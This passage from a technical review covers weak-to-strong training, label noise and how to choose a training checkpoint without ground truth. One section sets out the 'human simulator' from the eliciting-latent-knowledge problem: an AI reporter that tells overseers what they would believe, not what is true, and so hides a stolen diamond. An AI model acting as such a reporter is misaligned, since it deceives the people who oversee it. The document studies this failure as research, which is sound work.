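The last sum is the same for every label, so the averages differ only in the contribution of the true digit, which has a fifth of its original strength. A probe that compares averages can use this difference, and Ketha and Ramaswamy found that such a probe did about as well as theirs. But if most wolves are labeled "dog", the average for "dog" includes most of the wolves, and the probe learns the mistake.

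Some of the probe's advantage doesn't come from what the network learned. Except at low noise levels, probes on *untrained* networks with random weights also beat the trained network's output. Training usually improved the best probe, but in the MNIST test with 80% random labels, the best probe on the untrained network did at least as well. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used correct labels to pick the best layer, which a trainer without ground truth couldn't do.

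Other studies give further reasons for caution. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) found that large networks' representations were equally informative whether the training labels were noisy or clean, but that training on completely random labels made them worse than random features. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a wide network trained on shuffled labels classified only 15.9% of new examples correctly, yet the way it divided up the inputs carried 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits of information about the true class. A fine enough division of the inputs will match the true classes fairly well whether or not the network has learned them. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every training label wrong, accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance, but the predictions still carried information about the true class.

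### Whether the gap could time a stop

A follow-up by the same researchers, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), tracked probes throughout training. In most networks, the probe and the output improved together until the output peaked. The output's accuracy then fell sharply, while the best layers' probes declined less and leveled off higher. A trainer might therefore treat a growing gap between probe and output accuracy as a sign that the output has passed its peak, and return to a checkpoint from before the gap opened.

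Measuring this gap in accuracy requires correct labels for new examples, which Ketha and Ramaswamy had. If the noise is symmetric, held-out weak labels could replace the correct ones, because such noise shrinks accuracy gaps but usually doesn't reverse them. But then the trainer wouldn't need a probe and could stop training when the accuracy of the model's output on those weak labels peaks.

Another option is to count how often the probe and the output disagree on new inputs, which requires no held-out labels. Rising disagreement wouldn't show whether the probe or the output is getting worse, however. Ketha and Ramaswamy don't test either version as a stopping rule.

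The gap also depends on the probe. Logistic regression, a standard probe, was trained on the weak labels, and its accuracy in at least one or two layers usually followed the output's, including the decline. A trainer watching those layers would have seen little or no gap. In the 18-layer residual network, the main probe on some early layers was much more accurate than the output throughout training. At high noise levels, it was more accurate before training began than the network was at its best. A large gap in those layers therefore doesn't indicate that the turning point has passed.

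Probes may be more useful for repair. Ketha and Ramaswamy designed a probe that describes each class by a single direction, and copied these directions into the network's final layer. In most cases this improved the accuracy of networks that had memorized faulty labels, with no further training. It often failed in the residual network, whose last layers held no better information than its output. Many of the repaired networks got worse again when training on the faulty labels resumed.

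### Language models

These experiments used image networks. The closest evidence on language models comes from Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*. They fine-tuned four small pretrained 12-layer models on 12 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, with 15% of the labels wrong. After 50 epochs, they replaced some layers with layers from a model trained on correct labels, or retrained some layers on correctly labeled examples.

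Changing any single layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorization. In the two cases examined most closely, removing all of it required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. The layers gradually moved a mislabeled example toward its given class, much as the addition model of Du and colleagues built its wrong answers from many small contributions. Deeper layers mattered more on tasks where the model did better on new examples. These results agree with Maini and colleagues that memorization is spread across layers, but leave some room for the view that later layers matter more.

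Dankers and Titov studied where memorization happens. Neither they nor the image studies tested a stopping rule based on a language model's representations, so it is unknown whether the dimension would fall and rise in the same way. Pretraining organizes the representations before the student sees a weak label, so there might be little initial fall to observe. In a short run, a trainer would also have to measure the dimension more than once per epoch, as with Label Wave.

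## Why the signals fail when the supervisor's errors are predictable

Label-free signals mostly respond to memorization. They may not respond when the student imitates a predictable error, because the student learns that error the same way it learns the rest of the task.

On a yes-or-no task, a supervisor might be wrong on exactly the longest 20% of prompts and right on all the others. A student that perfectly imitates this supervisor matches 100% of the weak labels and is right 80% of the time, while a student that has perfectly learned the task matches 80% of the weak labels and is right 100% of the time.

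### Five signals on one training run

Suppose a student learns most of the task early, then picks up the supervisor's systematic errors on long prompts. The table shows three checkpoints from this invented run. The last row compares the student with a second, equally accurate student at each checkpoint. Within each length group, the two students' mistakes are unrelated.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
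|---|---|---|---|
| Right on short prompts | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Right on long prompts | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| True accuracy | 88% | 92% | 80% |
| Accuracy on held-out weak labels | 76% | 84% | 98% |
| Disagreement between two students | 21% | 13% | 3% |

The middle checkpoint is the best, but accuracy on held-out weak labels keeps rising until the end of training, so a patience rule would select the late checkpoint. This score rises because the model is learning to imitate the supervisor's predictable errors, whereas memorization would have lowered it. Holding out more labels would only give a more precise measure of how often the model agrees with the supervisor, which doesn't show how often it is correct.

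The training loss doesn't help either. If the supervisor's errors are random, a very low training loss is a sign of memorization. But here every weak label can be predicted from its prompt, so the loss can approach zero on both training and held-out labels.

Label Wave, which counts changed predictions, might work by luck. Between the middle and late checkpoints, the student switches to the wrong answer on 65% of the long prompts, or 13% of all prompts. If the switches happen within a few epochs, the count will rise and the method may stop near the right place, but if they happen gradually, the count may keep falling. The count would also rise if a student started out wrong on long prompts and then learned to answer them correctly, and stopping there would be a mistake. Label Wave did work on digits labelled as the next digit, but the student had to memorize those errors image by image.

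As the two students' error rises from 8% to 20%, their disagreement falls from 13% to 3% because both learn the same wrong rule.

The dimension of the representations rises when mislabelled examples spread out in directions that their new neighbors don't share. But if the supervisor mislabels long prompts, the student could use their shared length to shift them all in one direction, which would add little to the dimension. This is still a prediction, because Ma and colleagues tested their measure only on symmetric noise.

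### Equal error rates, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters. They used a language model to turn each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, into a list of numbers, then trained linear classifiers on these lists. The supervisors used only the first part of each list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled the remaining 13,000.

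With these labels, students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. On new questions, they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' errors. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the students were trained on limited data with a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then made equally accurate labels by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these were much more accurate than the labels themselves.

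One experiment combined random and predictable errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers per question. The student nearly matched the accuracy of the original labels because it filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones. For example, if the supervisor was right 75% of the time, flipping 20% of its labels would lower their accuracy to 65%. A student that is right 75% of the time would be ten points more accurate than its labels without correcting any of the supervisor's own mistakes.

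In another experiment, they compared a weak model's labels with five artificial sets that had the same accuracy. They made each set by flipping correct labels, choosing

- random examples;
- the longest prompts;
- the shortest prompts;
- the examples on which a large model trained on ground truth was least confident;
- the examples on which that model was most confidently right.

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, and so did the course of training. With the weak model's labels, students often improved for a while and then overfitted as they learned its errors, though the confidence loss reduced this overfitting. When the longest prompts were the mislabelled ones, overfitting came much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout. A stopping time that suits one kind of error can therefore be far too early or too late for another, even at the same error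 rate. Burns and colleagues add that random errors are easy to recover from, but that we can learn little from them about supervision by people, whose errors have their own structure.

The most extreme test made imitation trivial by adding a line to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked the student for its own. With ordinary training, average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046, from about 0.8. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

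A student that copies the answer from the prompt would score almost perfectly on held-out weak labels, because the held-out prompts contain the answer too. Copying a word is probably also so easy to learn that the early period that the confidence loss depends on is very short or never occurs.

### Predictable errors in real datasets

Errors that students can learn also occur outside such artificial tests. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, looked for them in Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with faulty labels. They trained an image network on half the photographs and tested it against the weak labels of the other half.

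If the errors depended only on the true class, nothing in a photograph of a jacket would indicate whether its label was wrong, and the network could do no better than give every jacket the label that jackets most often receive. Using a subset with corrected labels, Chen and colleagues calculated that even this strategy would disagree with 38% of the weak labels. The network disagreed with only 16%. This difference is far too large to be chance, so the network must have learned mistakes that carry over to new photographs. On this dataset, accuracy on held-out weak labels therefore partly measures how well the network imitates the supervisor's mistakes.

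They also created predictable errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a network on correct labels, recorded which wrong class it rated most probable for each image over the course of training, and gave that label to the most confusable images. New networks fit these errors more easily than the same number of random errors, and their true accuracy peaked much lower and then fell by less. On MNIST, it began to fall very early in training. When errors are predictable, much of the damage may therefore occur before the peak, so even stopping at exactly the right time would recover less accuracy.

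Human annotators seem to cause similar problems. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks overfit human errors on CIFAR images more than an equal rate of artificial errors, and suggested this is because people tend to mislabel misleading images. However, in Yuan and colleagues' tests, Label Wave came within a point of the best checkpoint on both human and input-dependent errors. Those errors were probably only partly predictable, so the students still had to memorize many of them.

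A *spurious correlation* is another source of predictable errors. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor may rely on the background and mislabel a cow on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse what a student learns from such a supervisor. In their theory, both models are linear, and a minority of examples have an unusual background. The size of this minority can differ between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels for the student.

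If the two shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor, given enough weak labels. If they differ, the student can fail even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Experiments with image classifiers supported the theory. A trainer who doesn't know which examples are atypical can't easily measure this difference.

Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved results across ten pairs of models without anyone having to mark the atypical examples. But the method relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right, and a student that has fully learned its supervisor's predictable mistakes will be confident about those too. The study compares students after training has finished, so it doesn't show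 when training should have stopped.

### What a disagreement between checkpoints leaves open

The failures on long prompts have a common cause. On a yes-or-no task, whenever two checkpoints disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of inputs on which they disagree and *q* the share of those disagreements that the later checkpoint gets right. The later checkpoint gains *dq* in accuracy and loses *d*(1 − *q*), so

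$$\text{accuracy of later} - \text{accuracy of earlier} = d\,(2q - 1)$$

A trainer can measure *d* on unlabelled inputs as precisely as needed, but measuring *q* requires ground truth. When the checkpoints disagree on 10% of inputs, the later one is 4 percentage points more accurate if *q* is 0.7 and 4 points less accurate if *q* is 0.3. With more than two classes, both checkpoints can be wrong on an input where they disagree. The difference in accuracy is then *d* times the gap between their shares of correct answers on the disputed inputs, and measuring that gap still requires ground truth.

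Stopping on held-out weak labels amounts to estimating *q* from how often the supervisor agrees with the later checkpoint on the disputed inputs. This works well if the supervisor is right about most of those inputs, whichever checkpoint is right. The supervisor's accuracy on other inputs doesn't matter.

Suppose that, between the middle and late checkpoints in the long-prompt example, the student's only changes are corrections on short prompts and new mistakes on long ones. The corrections affect 1.6% of all prompts and the new mistakes 13%, so *d* is 14.6%, *q* is about 0.11, and the late checkpoint is 11.4 points less accurate. The supervisor's labels still match the late checkpoint's answers on every prompt where the two checkpoints disagree, because the supervisor is right on the short ones and the student has copied its mistakes on the long ones. The supervisor is right on 80% of all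 prompts, but on only about 11% of those where the checkpoints disagree.

### Two worlds with the same data

Better use of the same data can't solve this problem. A second world could have the same prompts and weak labels, but a supervisor that is right about the long prompts too. The student trains only on prompts and weak labels, so each checkpoint is identical in both worlds, including its loss, predictions and representations. Any rule that works without ground truth must therefore choose the same checkpoint in both.

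| True accuracy | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong on long prompts | 88% | 92% | 80% |
| Supervisor right on all prompts | 76% | 84% | 98% |

Whichever of these checkpoints the rule selects, it will be at least 11 points below the best one in one of the two worlds.

In this example, the trainer could reasonably rule out the second world because no sensible task reverses its answers when a prompt passes a certain length. But that judgment relies on knowing which answers are plausible, and this knowledge doesn't come from the data. Ruling out a world is much harder when the supervisor's mistakes look like reasonable answers, or when the task is too difficult for people to check.

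Li and Cai prove a result of this kind for choosing between supervisors. In their construction, the correct answer is a number, and each input consists of three independent coin flips *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1. There are two supervisors, which answer

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so with unlimited labels it learns 2*u* + *z* from supervisor 1 and −2*u* + *z* from supervisor 2. The truth is ½*u* + *v* in world A and −½*u* − *v* in world B.

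An answer's average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in its difference from the truth. In world A, supervisor 1 differs from the truth by 1.5*u* + *z*, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student differs by 1.5*u* + *z* − *v*, so the student's error is 4.25.

| | Supervisor 1 | Its student | Supervisor 2 | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in world A | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
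| Error in world B | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The student of supervisor 1 is worse than its supervisor in world A and better in world B, but the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are the same in both worlds. Any procedure that decides without ground truth whether a student has improved on its supervisor is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The student is capable of the task, because training on the truth would give it an error of 1 in either world.

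A trainer could also have the student learn from a weighted average of the supervisors' answers. The best weight for supervisor 1 is 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Any procedure that chooses the weights without ground truth has an expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible in one of the worlds.

Comparing more supervisors shows how their errors differ, but not what error they all share. If every supervisor's answers were too high by the same amount, they would look the same as accurate answers to a task whose true values were that much higher.

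#### From supervisors to checkpoints

The theorems of Li and Cai apply to linear learners with squared loss. They also assume that every supervisor's labels go through the same learning procedure, with a stopping time that doesn't depend on the labels. In checkpoint selection, the supervisor stays the same but the stopping time varies, and a label-free rule may use the weak labels to set it. The theorems therefore don't directly cover stopping rules, and the figures of one half and 0.25 don't carry over.

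One step of the argument does carry over, because it is ordinary algebra. For any two sets of predictions $s_a$ and $s_b$, whatever network or training method produced them, the difference in average squared error from the truth *f* is

$$E_b - E_a = \mathbb{E}[s_b^2] - \mathbb{E}[s_a^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(s_b - s_a)]$$

The first two averages require only the predictions, but the last requires the truth. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, the first two averages cancel and the formula reduces to the identity with *d* and *q*. So the trainer lacks only one number to compare two checkpoints of any network, but can't get it from unlabelled data without assuming something about the truth.

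The symmetric noise assumption is that the errors are unrelated to anything the student can learn, so the weak labels can be used to judge disagreements fairly. Li and Cai study other assumptions, such as knowing the exact rule by which each supervisor learned from the truth. These assumptions supply some, and sometimes all, of the missing information, but they can't be checked with unlabelled data.

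The right assumption can differ between supervisors that look similar. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. If the supervisor's penalty was too weak, it has fitted some of the noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can often do better. If the supervisor's penalty was too strong, its weights are too small, and no choice of penalty lets the student beat it. The student could learn the supervisor's errors in either case, but shrinking the weights counteracts those errors in the first case and makes them worse in the second.

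Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty if the student's own penalty better suits the structure of the task. They suggest that pretraining could provide this advantage.

A label-free rule can still work on a particular task. When it does, it works because its assumption about the errors is roughly right, but we can't use the rule itself to check that assumption.

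### Other models as judges

A trainer could ask other models to judge the disputed inputs, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

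Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of the ground truth to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions that it got wrong itself. A weak supervisor grading a better student has the same problem.

Taking a majority vote among models doesn't necessarily help. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

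Another option is to rely on what the student already knows. Some methods try to extract a model's knowledge without labels, for example by looking for a direction in its internal activity that consistently separates statements from their opposites. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods where something other than truth stood out, and also tested methods that learn from correct labels on easier questions.

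In one test, a language model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. Adding a line saying that a professor favored one of the answers, picked at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense usually by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

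Combining several predictors helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show how well these methods would work for choosing between checkpoints, but they found that the most prominent distinction in a model may not be between true and false. If the student has learned to predict its supervisor well, what the supervisor would say could be a similarly prominent feature. The researchers warn that such failures can stay hidden without ground truth.

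### Larger students and the human simulator

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. They also cite earlier studies in which models had trouble matching another model's predictions even when they were large enough to do so. If capable students find a supervisor's errors hard to learn, those errors are less predictable for them, and the problem may shrink as students improve.

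This is some reassurance about the students in those experiments, but a student that copies fewer errors can still copy many, and the largest reward models got worse before the end of their first epoch. Human supervisors' errors may also be easier to predict than a small model's, because students are pretrained on human writing. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, large students copied it, so size doesn't protect a student from errors that are easy to predict.

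*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes where this could lead, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. People train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could become a *direct translator*, which states what the system has worked out about the vault, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

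If the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the wrong label and the direct translator doesn't, so training favors the simulator. In the long-prompt example, the perfect imitator has the same advantage over the perfect student. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they see plausible ways to make them rare and think the problem is hard even without them. The two reporters differ only on cases where people would be fooled. If people label only the cases they can judge correctly, both reporters therefore have the same loss, and *d* in the identity is zero on all of those cases.

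This worst-case thought experiment doesn't show that any existing model has become a human simulator, or how likely that is. Researchers have also looked for ways to penalize a simulator without ground truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one idea, which is to reward a reporter whose answers are hard to predict or depend closely on the system's internal state. A human simulator's answers should vary less, because they depend only on what a person can see.

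The center's counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. When a person watching the video would be unsure what happened, the simulator picks one of the possibilities that fit the video, more or less at random. Its answers then vary and depend on the internal state, but the simulator still isn't reporting what the system has worked out about the diamond.

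## What a small number of trusted labels adds

Without ground truth, a trainer can measure how often two checkpoints disagree but not how often the later one is right when they do. A few dozen trusted labels can often show which checkpoint is better, provided the trainer uses them on inputs where the two disagree.

### Labelling the disagreements

When two checkpoints give the same answer, a trusted label raises or lowers both scores together, so it doesn't help rank them. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* describes how McNemar's test, a standard way to compare paired results, counts only the pairs whose two results differ. If neither checkpoint is better, these pairs split like tosses of a fair coin.

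Suppose the later checkpoint is right on 30% of the disagreements in a yes-or-no task. The trainer wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The normal approximation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* also uses for testing a proportion, gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}}{0.5 - 0.3}\right)^2 \approx 47$$

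If the checkpoints disagree on 10% of inputs, random labelling takes about 470 labels to cover as many disagreements as about 47 labels would if we labelled only disagreements.

| Later checkpoint right on | Accuracy lost by keeping it | Labels on disagreements | Labels on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of disagreements | 2 points | 194 | 1,940 |
| 30% | 4 points | 47 | 470 |
| 20% | 6 points | 20 | 200 |

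The approximation slightly underestimates how many labels are needed. With exact binomial probabilities, the 30% case takes 49 labels, and the trainer rejects the later checkpoint if it is right on 17 or fewer of them. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact test detects real differences considerably less often than the alternatives.

A trainer who has to keep one of the two checkpoints can decide with less evidence. In the 30% case, keeping the checkpoint that matches more of 15 trusted labels picks the better one 95% of the time.

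The inputs to label should be new and drawn at random from all those on which the checkpoints disagree. Labelling only the cases that are easy to judge could favor the wrong checkpoint. The result shows only which checkpoint is better. To find out how accurate that checkpoint is, the trainer also needs trusted labels on inputs drawn at random from the full set, not just from the disagreements.

With many checkpoints, the trainer doesn't have to test every pair. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) describes CODA, a method that estimates how often each candidate confuses each class with another, then requests the label that should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best. Kay and colleagues tested it on 26 tasks, many of which included checkpoints saved throughout training. In over half of the cases, CODA found a candidate within one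 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and in over 80% with fewer than 100. On two tasks with unbalanced classes, it did worse than random sampling.

CODA uses the consensus of the candidate checkpoints as its first guess at the truth. If most of them have learned the same mistakes, this guess favors the checkpoints that repeat those mistakes most, and CODA must first use the trusted labels to correct this bias.

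### Why a larger student doesn't need more labels

Li and Cai calculate how many trusted labels are needed to choose the weight for each of several supervisors. In their linear setting, a student trained on a weighted average of the supervisors' labels makes the same predictions as training one student per supervisor and averaging their predictions with the same weights. With *m* supervisors, the trainer is therefore choosing among weighted averages of *m* fixed sets of predictions. To compare these averages, the trainer needs to know only the components of the truth along the differences between the sets, at most *m* − 1 of which are independent.

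They call the number of directions still unknown the unresolved trace. It needn't be a whole number, because knowing how the supervisors were trained can partly resolve a direction. If *u* is this number and *n* is the number of trusted labels, then the expected error above that of the best blend satisfies

$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \frac{v^2 u}{n}$$

where *v*² bounds the average squared difference between a trusted label and what the trainer already knew about the answer. With four supervisors, no such knowledge and *v*² = 1, 100 labels keep the excess below 0.03 on average, and 300 keep it below 0.01. This holds whether the student represents each input by a hundred numbers or a million. Li and Cai also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, although their constant is small. In simulations with 2, 4 and 8 unresolved directions,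 the excess error was proportional to 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65.

Excess error grows more slowly with the number of supervisors when a single supervisor is better than any blend. In simulations that increased the number of supervisors from 2 to 512, it rose from 0.5 to 7.1 (in the same units) in this case, compared with 1 to 511 when the best choice was a blend of all of them.

The theorem covers supervisors, not checkpoints, but comparing two checkpoints also involves only one unknown number, so the calculation that gave 47 labels didn't involve the size of the student.

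Li and Cai assume that the trusted labels fall on random inputs, and they show that random labeling can miss rare types of input. If a type makes up 1% of the data, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including none of it. When two checkpoints differ mainly on that type, labeling a sample of the inputs on which they disagree avoids the problem.

A trainer could also train on the trusted labels. In a Gaussian version of their model, Li and Cai show that combining weak supervisors with trusted labels beats any method that uses the trusted labels alone. This holds when the trusted labels are few compared with the complexity of the task and some blend of students comes close to the truth.

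### Borrowed stopping times and planted errors

When trusted labels for the task are too expensive, a trainer can find the best stopping time on other tasks with known answers and reuse it. This assumes that the student will start to overfit to the supervisor's errors at a similar point on the new task. It may not, because the supervisor may make a different kind of error there, and the kind of error changed how soon students overfitted in tests by Burns and colleagues.

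There is little direct evidence on borrowed stopping times. The closest comes from using validation data from a different source to choose between models. Kay and colleagues cite some studies in which accuracy on the two sources rose and fell together, and others in which it was unrelated or moved in opposite directions. They conclude that such validation data isn't reliable in general. A trainer can at least check how much the best stopping time varies across the tasks with known answers. If it ranges from a fifth of the way through training to the end, the average is a poor guide to when to stop on the next task.

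Another substitute is to plant wrong labels and watch when the student learns them. Suppose the trainer flips 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no labels at random. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, about 160 of the flips create wrong labels and 40 correct the supervisor's mistakes. The trainer can see when the student starts to fit the flipped labels without any ground truth, but like other probes with random labels, this method detects only memorization.

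The trainer can use planted errors to detect imitation only if the errors follow a rule. For example, the trainer could flip the labels of all prompts that mention a color, then compare the student's answers on new prompts of this kind with held-out weak labels. Once the student gives the opposite answer on most of them, it has had time to learn a rule of that difficulty. This helps only if the supervisor's own errors are about as easy to learn, which the trainer usually can't know. Planted errors can also harm the student, so the trainer should train a separate copy on them, though its turning point may differ from the original's.

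### Several supervisors with different faults

If supervisors make different mistakes, their agreement can indicate which labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used this to train a model that scores each step of a biological argument, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. A large language model labelled each step under three different prompts. Three smaller models labelled each step by completing the argument from there and checking how often they reached the right conclusion. The majority vote became the training label.

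The method sorts the steps by how much the label sources agree on the step itself and how much they agree, on average, on the 20 most similar steps. Neither measure depends on whether similar steps received the *same* label.

Chan and colleagues had the trained model choose the best of eight arguments for each question, then scored the conclusions by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Combining all the label sources gave an average F1 of 68.5, versus 66.9 for a single source. On a type of cell absent from the training data, about 100,000 selected arguments gave an F1 of roughly 64.5, slightly more than the 64.0 from all 351,000. Training only on steps where both measures were high, about 62% of the labels, gave nearly the same result as training on all of them.

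These gains are small, and the method still needs some ground truth. Every label source had access to the correct final answer, so the trainer needs the correct answer to each training question, though not a correct label for each step. The accompanying theory also assumes that the agreement measures give the true probability that a label is correct, and that similar steps have the same true label.

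If every supervisor is wrong about long prompts, the labels on those prompts and their neighbors will all look reliable. Three of the study's six sources were the same model with different prompts, so they probably share some faults. The study uses its measures to select training labels and doesn't test whether the same measures could select a checkpoint.

### Learning when to trust the supervisor

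*Trust Functions* uses ground truth from related tasks to estimate which weak labels are right. A small network learns from labelled examples to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct, based on the supervisor's internal activity at the end of the answer. The network then scores the weak labels on the new task, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones. The table compares this student with students trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and on the same number of correct labels.

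| Task and student | Random weak labels | Trusted by the network | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Filtering closed most of the gap on general knowledge and mathematics, but chess results depended heavily on the models. The general-knowledge tests also used ground truth to set how many labels to keep.

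The network needs a fair number of labelled examples. When the labelled chess puzzles came from the same collection as the unlabelled ones, its AUC for telling right labels from wrong ones was 0.76 with 100 examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions averaged 0.92 on five other sets, but one trained on chess reached only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. The method therefore assumes that correct answers leave similar traces in the supervisor on the old and new tasks.

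Deciding how high a weak label's score must be to keep it can take more trusted labels. In one test, researchers used 3,000 correct chess labels to find a cutoff at which no more than 10% of the kept labels should be wrong. The cutoff kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. But after correcting for having tried many cutoffs, the researchers could no longer guarantee the 10% limit for any cutoff.

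A trainer might use the same scores to filter a held-out set and stop training when the student does best on it. But the filter favors easy examples. With one mathematics supervisor, it kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems and only 14 of the 890 hardest. If checkpoints disagree mostly on hard problems, the filtered labels could be almost all correct and still include few that help choose between checkpoints.

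### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

These results suggest the following order of work, although the evidence for each step comes from separate studies.

1. **Choose candidates without ground truth.** Save checkpoints several times per epoch. Keep the one that scores best on held-out weak labels, the one Label Wave selects, the last one, and at least one from much earlier, because predictable errors can push the best score on weak labels to the end of training. Then measure how often the candidates disagree on new inputs. If they disagree on only 1%, a wrong choice costs at most one percentage point, and the trainer can stop here.

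2. **Check whether the student can predict the supervisor's errors.** Obtain trusted labels for about 100 random new inputs. A supervisor that is right 80% of the time will be wrong on about 20 of them. If an early checkpoint repeats 6 of these mistakes and a late one repeats 18, the student is learning to imitate. A rise like this is better evidence than a single high count, since both models may find the same inputs difficult. If the count stays low, held-out weak labels are a reasonable basis for the choice, though 20 mistakes can't rule out a rare pattern.

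3. **Label a sample of disagreements.** If the student does imitate, pick the two most promising candidates, draw about 50 inputs on which they disagree, and obtain trusted labels. The person labelling them shouldn't see which checkpoint gave which answer, or what the supervisor said. Fix the number in advance, because checking after every label and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms.

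4. **Decide.** In the long-prompt example, the middle and late checkpoints disagree on 14.6% of prompts, so the trainer needs about 340 unlabelled prompts to find 50 disagreements. The late checkpoint would be right on only five or six of these, which clearly favors the middle one. A result such as 22 out of 49 would settle less. With 10% disagreement, it would leave the later checkpoint anywhere from about four points worse to two points better, so the trainer could keep either or buy more labels.

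The whole procedure takes about 150 trusted labels. If a trainer has only 50, it is better to skip the second step and use them on disagreements, because these labels rank the checkpoints whatever kind of errors the supervisor makes.

### When nobody can supply a trusted label

On a yes-or-no task, the trainer can do part of the second step without trusted labels, because any agreement with the weak labels beyond the supervisor's accuracy must come from copied mistakes. If the trainer has reason to think the supervisor is right at most 80% of the time, and the student matches 98% of held-out weak labels, the student copies at least 90% of the mistakes.

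The choice between checkpoints then depends on an assumption about the disputed inputs, which the trainer should state. Suppose the supervisor agrees with the later checkpoint on a share *a* of these inputs and is right on at least a share *r*. The later checkpoint must then be right on at least *a* + *r* − 1. With *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, that is 60%, so the later checkpoint is better. But *r* has to come from outside knowledge about the disputed inputs, since the supervisor's overall accuracy can be far higher than its accuracy on them, as in the long-prompt example. Li and Cai use a similar approach to judge whether a student has beaten its supervisor. If outside knowledge limits how far the truth can be from a reference guess, that limit is sometimes enough to decide without trusted labels.

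If no such assumption is credible, always choosing the earlier checkpoint isn't a safe default. In one of the two worlds with identical data, the supervisor is right about long prompts, and choosing the middle checkpoint over the late one would lose 14 points.

The trainer can instead keep both checkpoints and give an answer only when they agree. In that example they agree on 85% of prompts, and the shared answer is right 92% of the time in one world and 98% in the other. The trainer would send the remaining 15% to a slower method or hold them until the correct answers are known. This protects against choosing the wrong checkpoint, but not against mistakes both have already learned.
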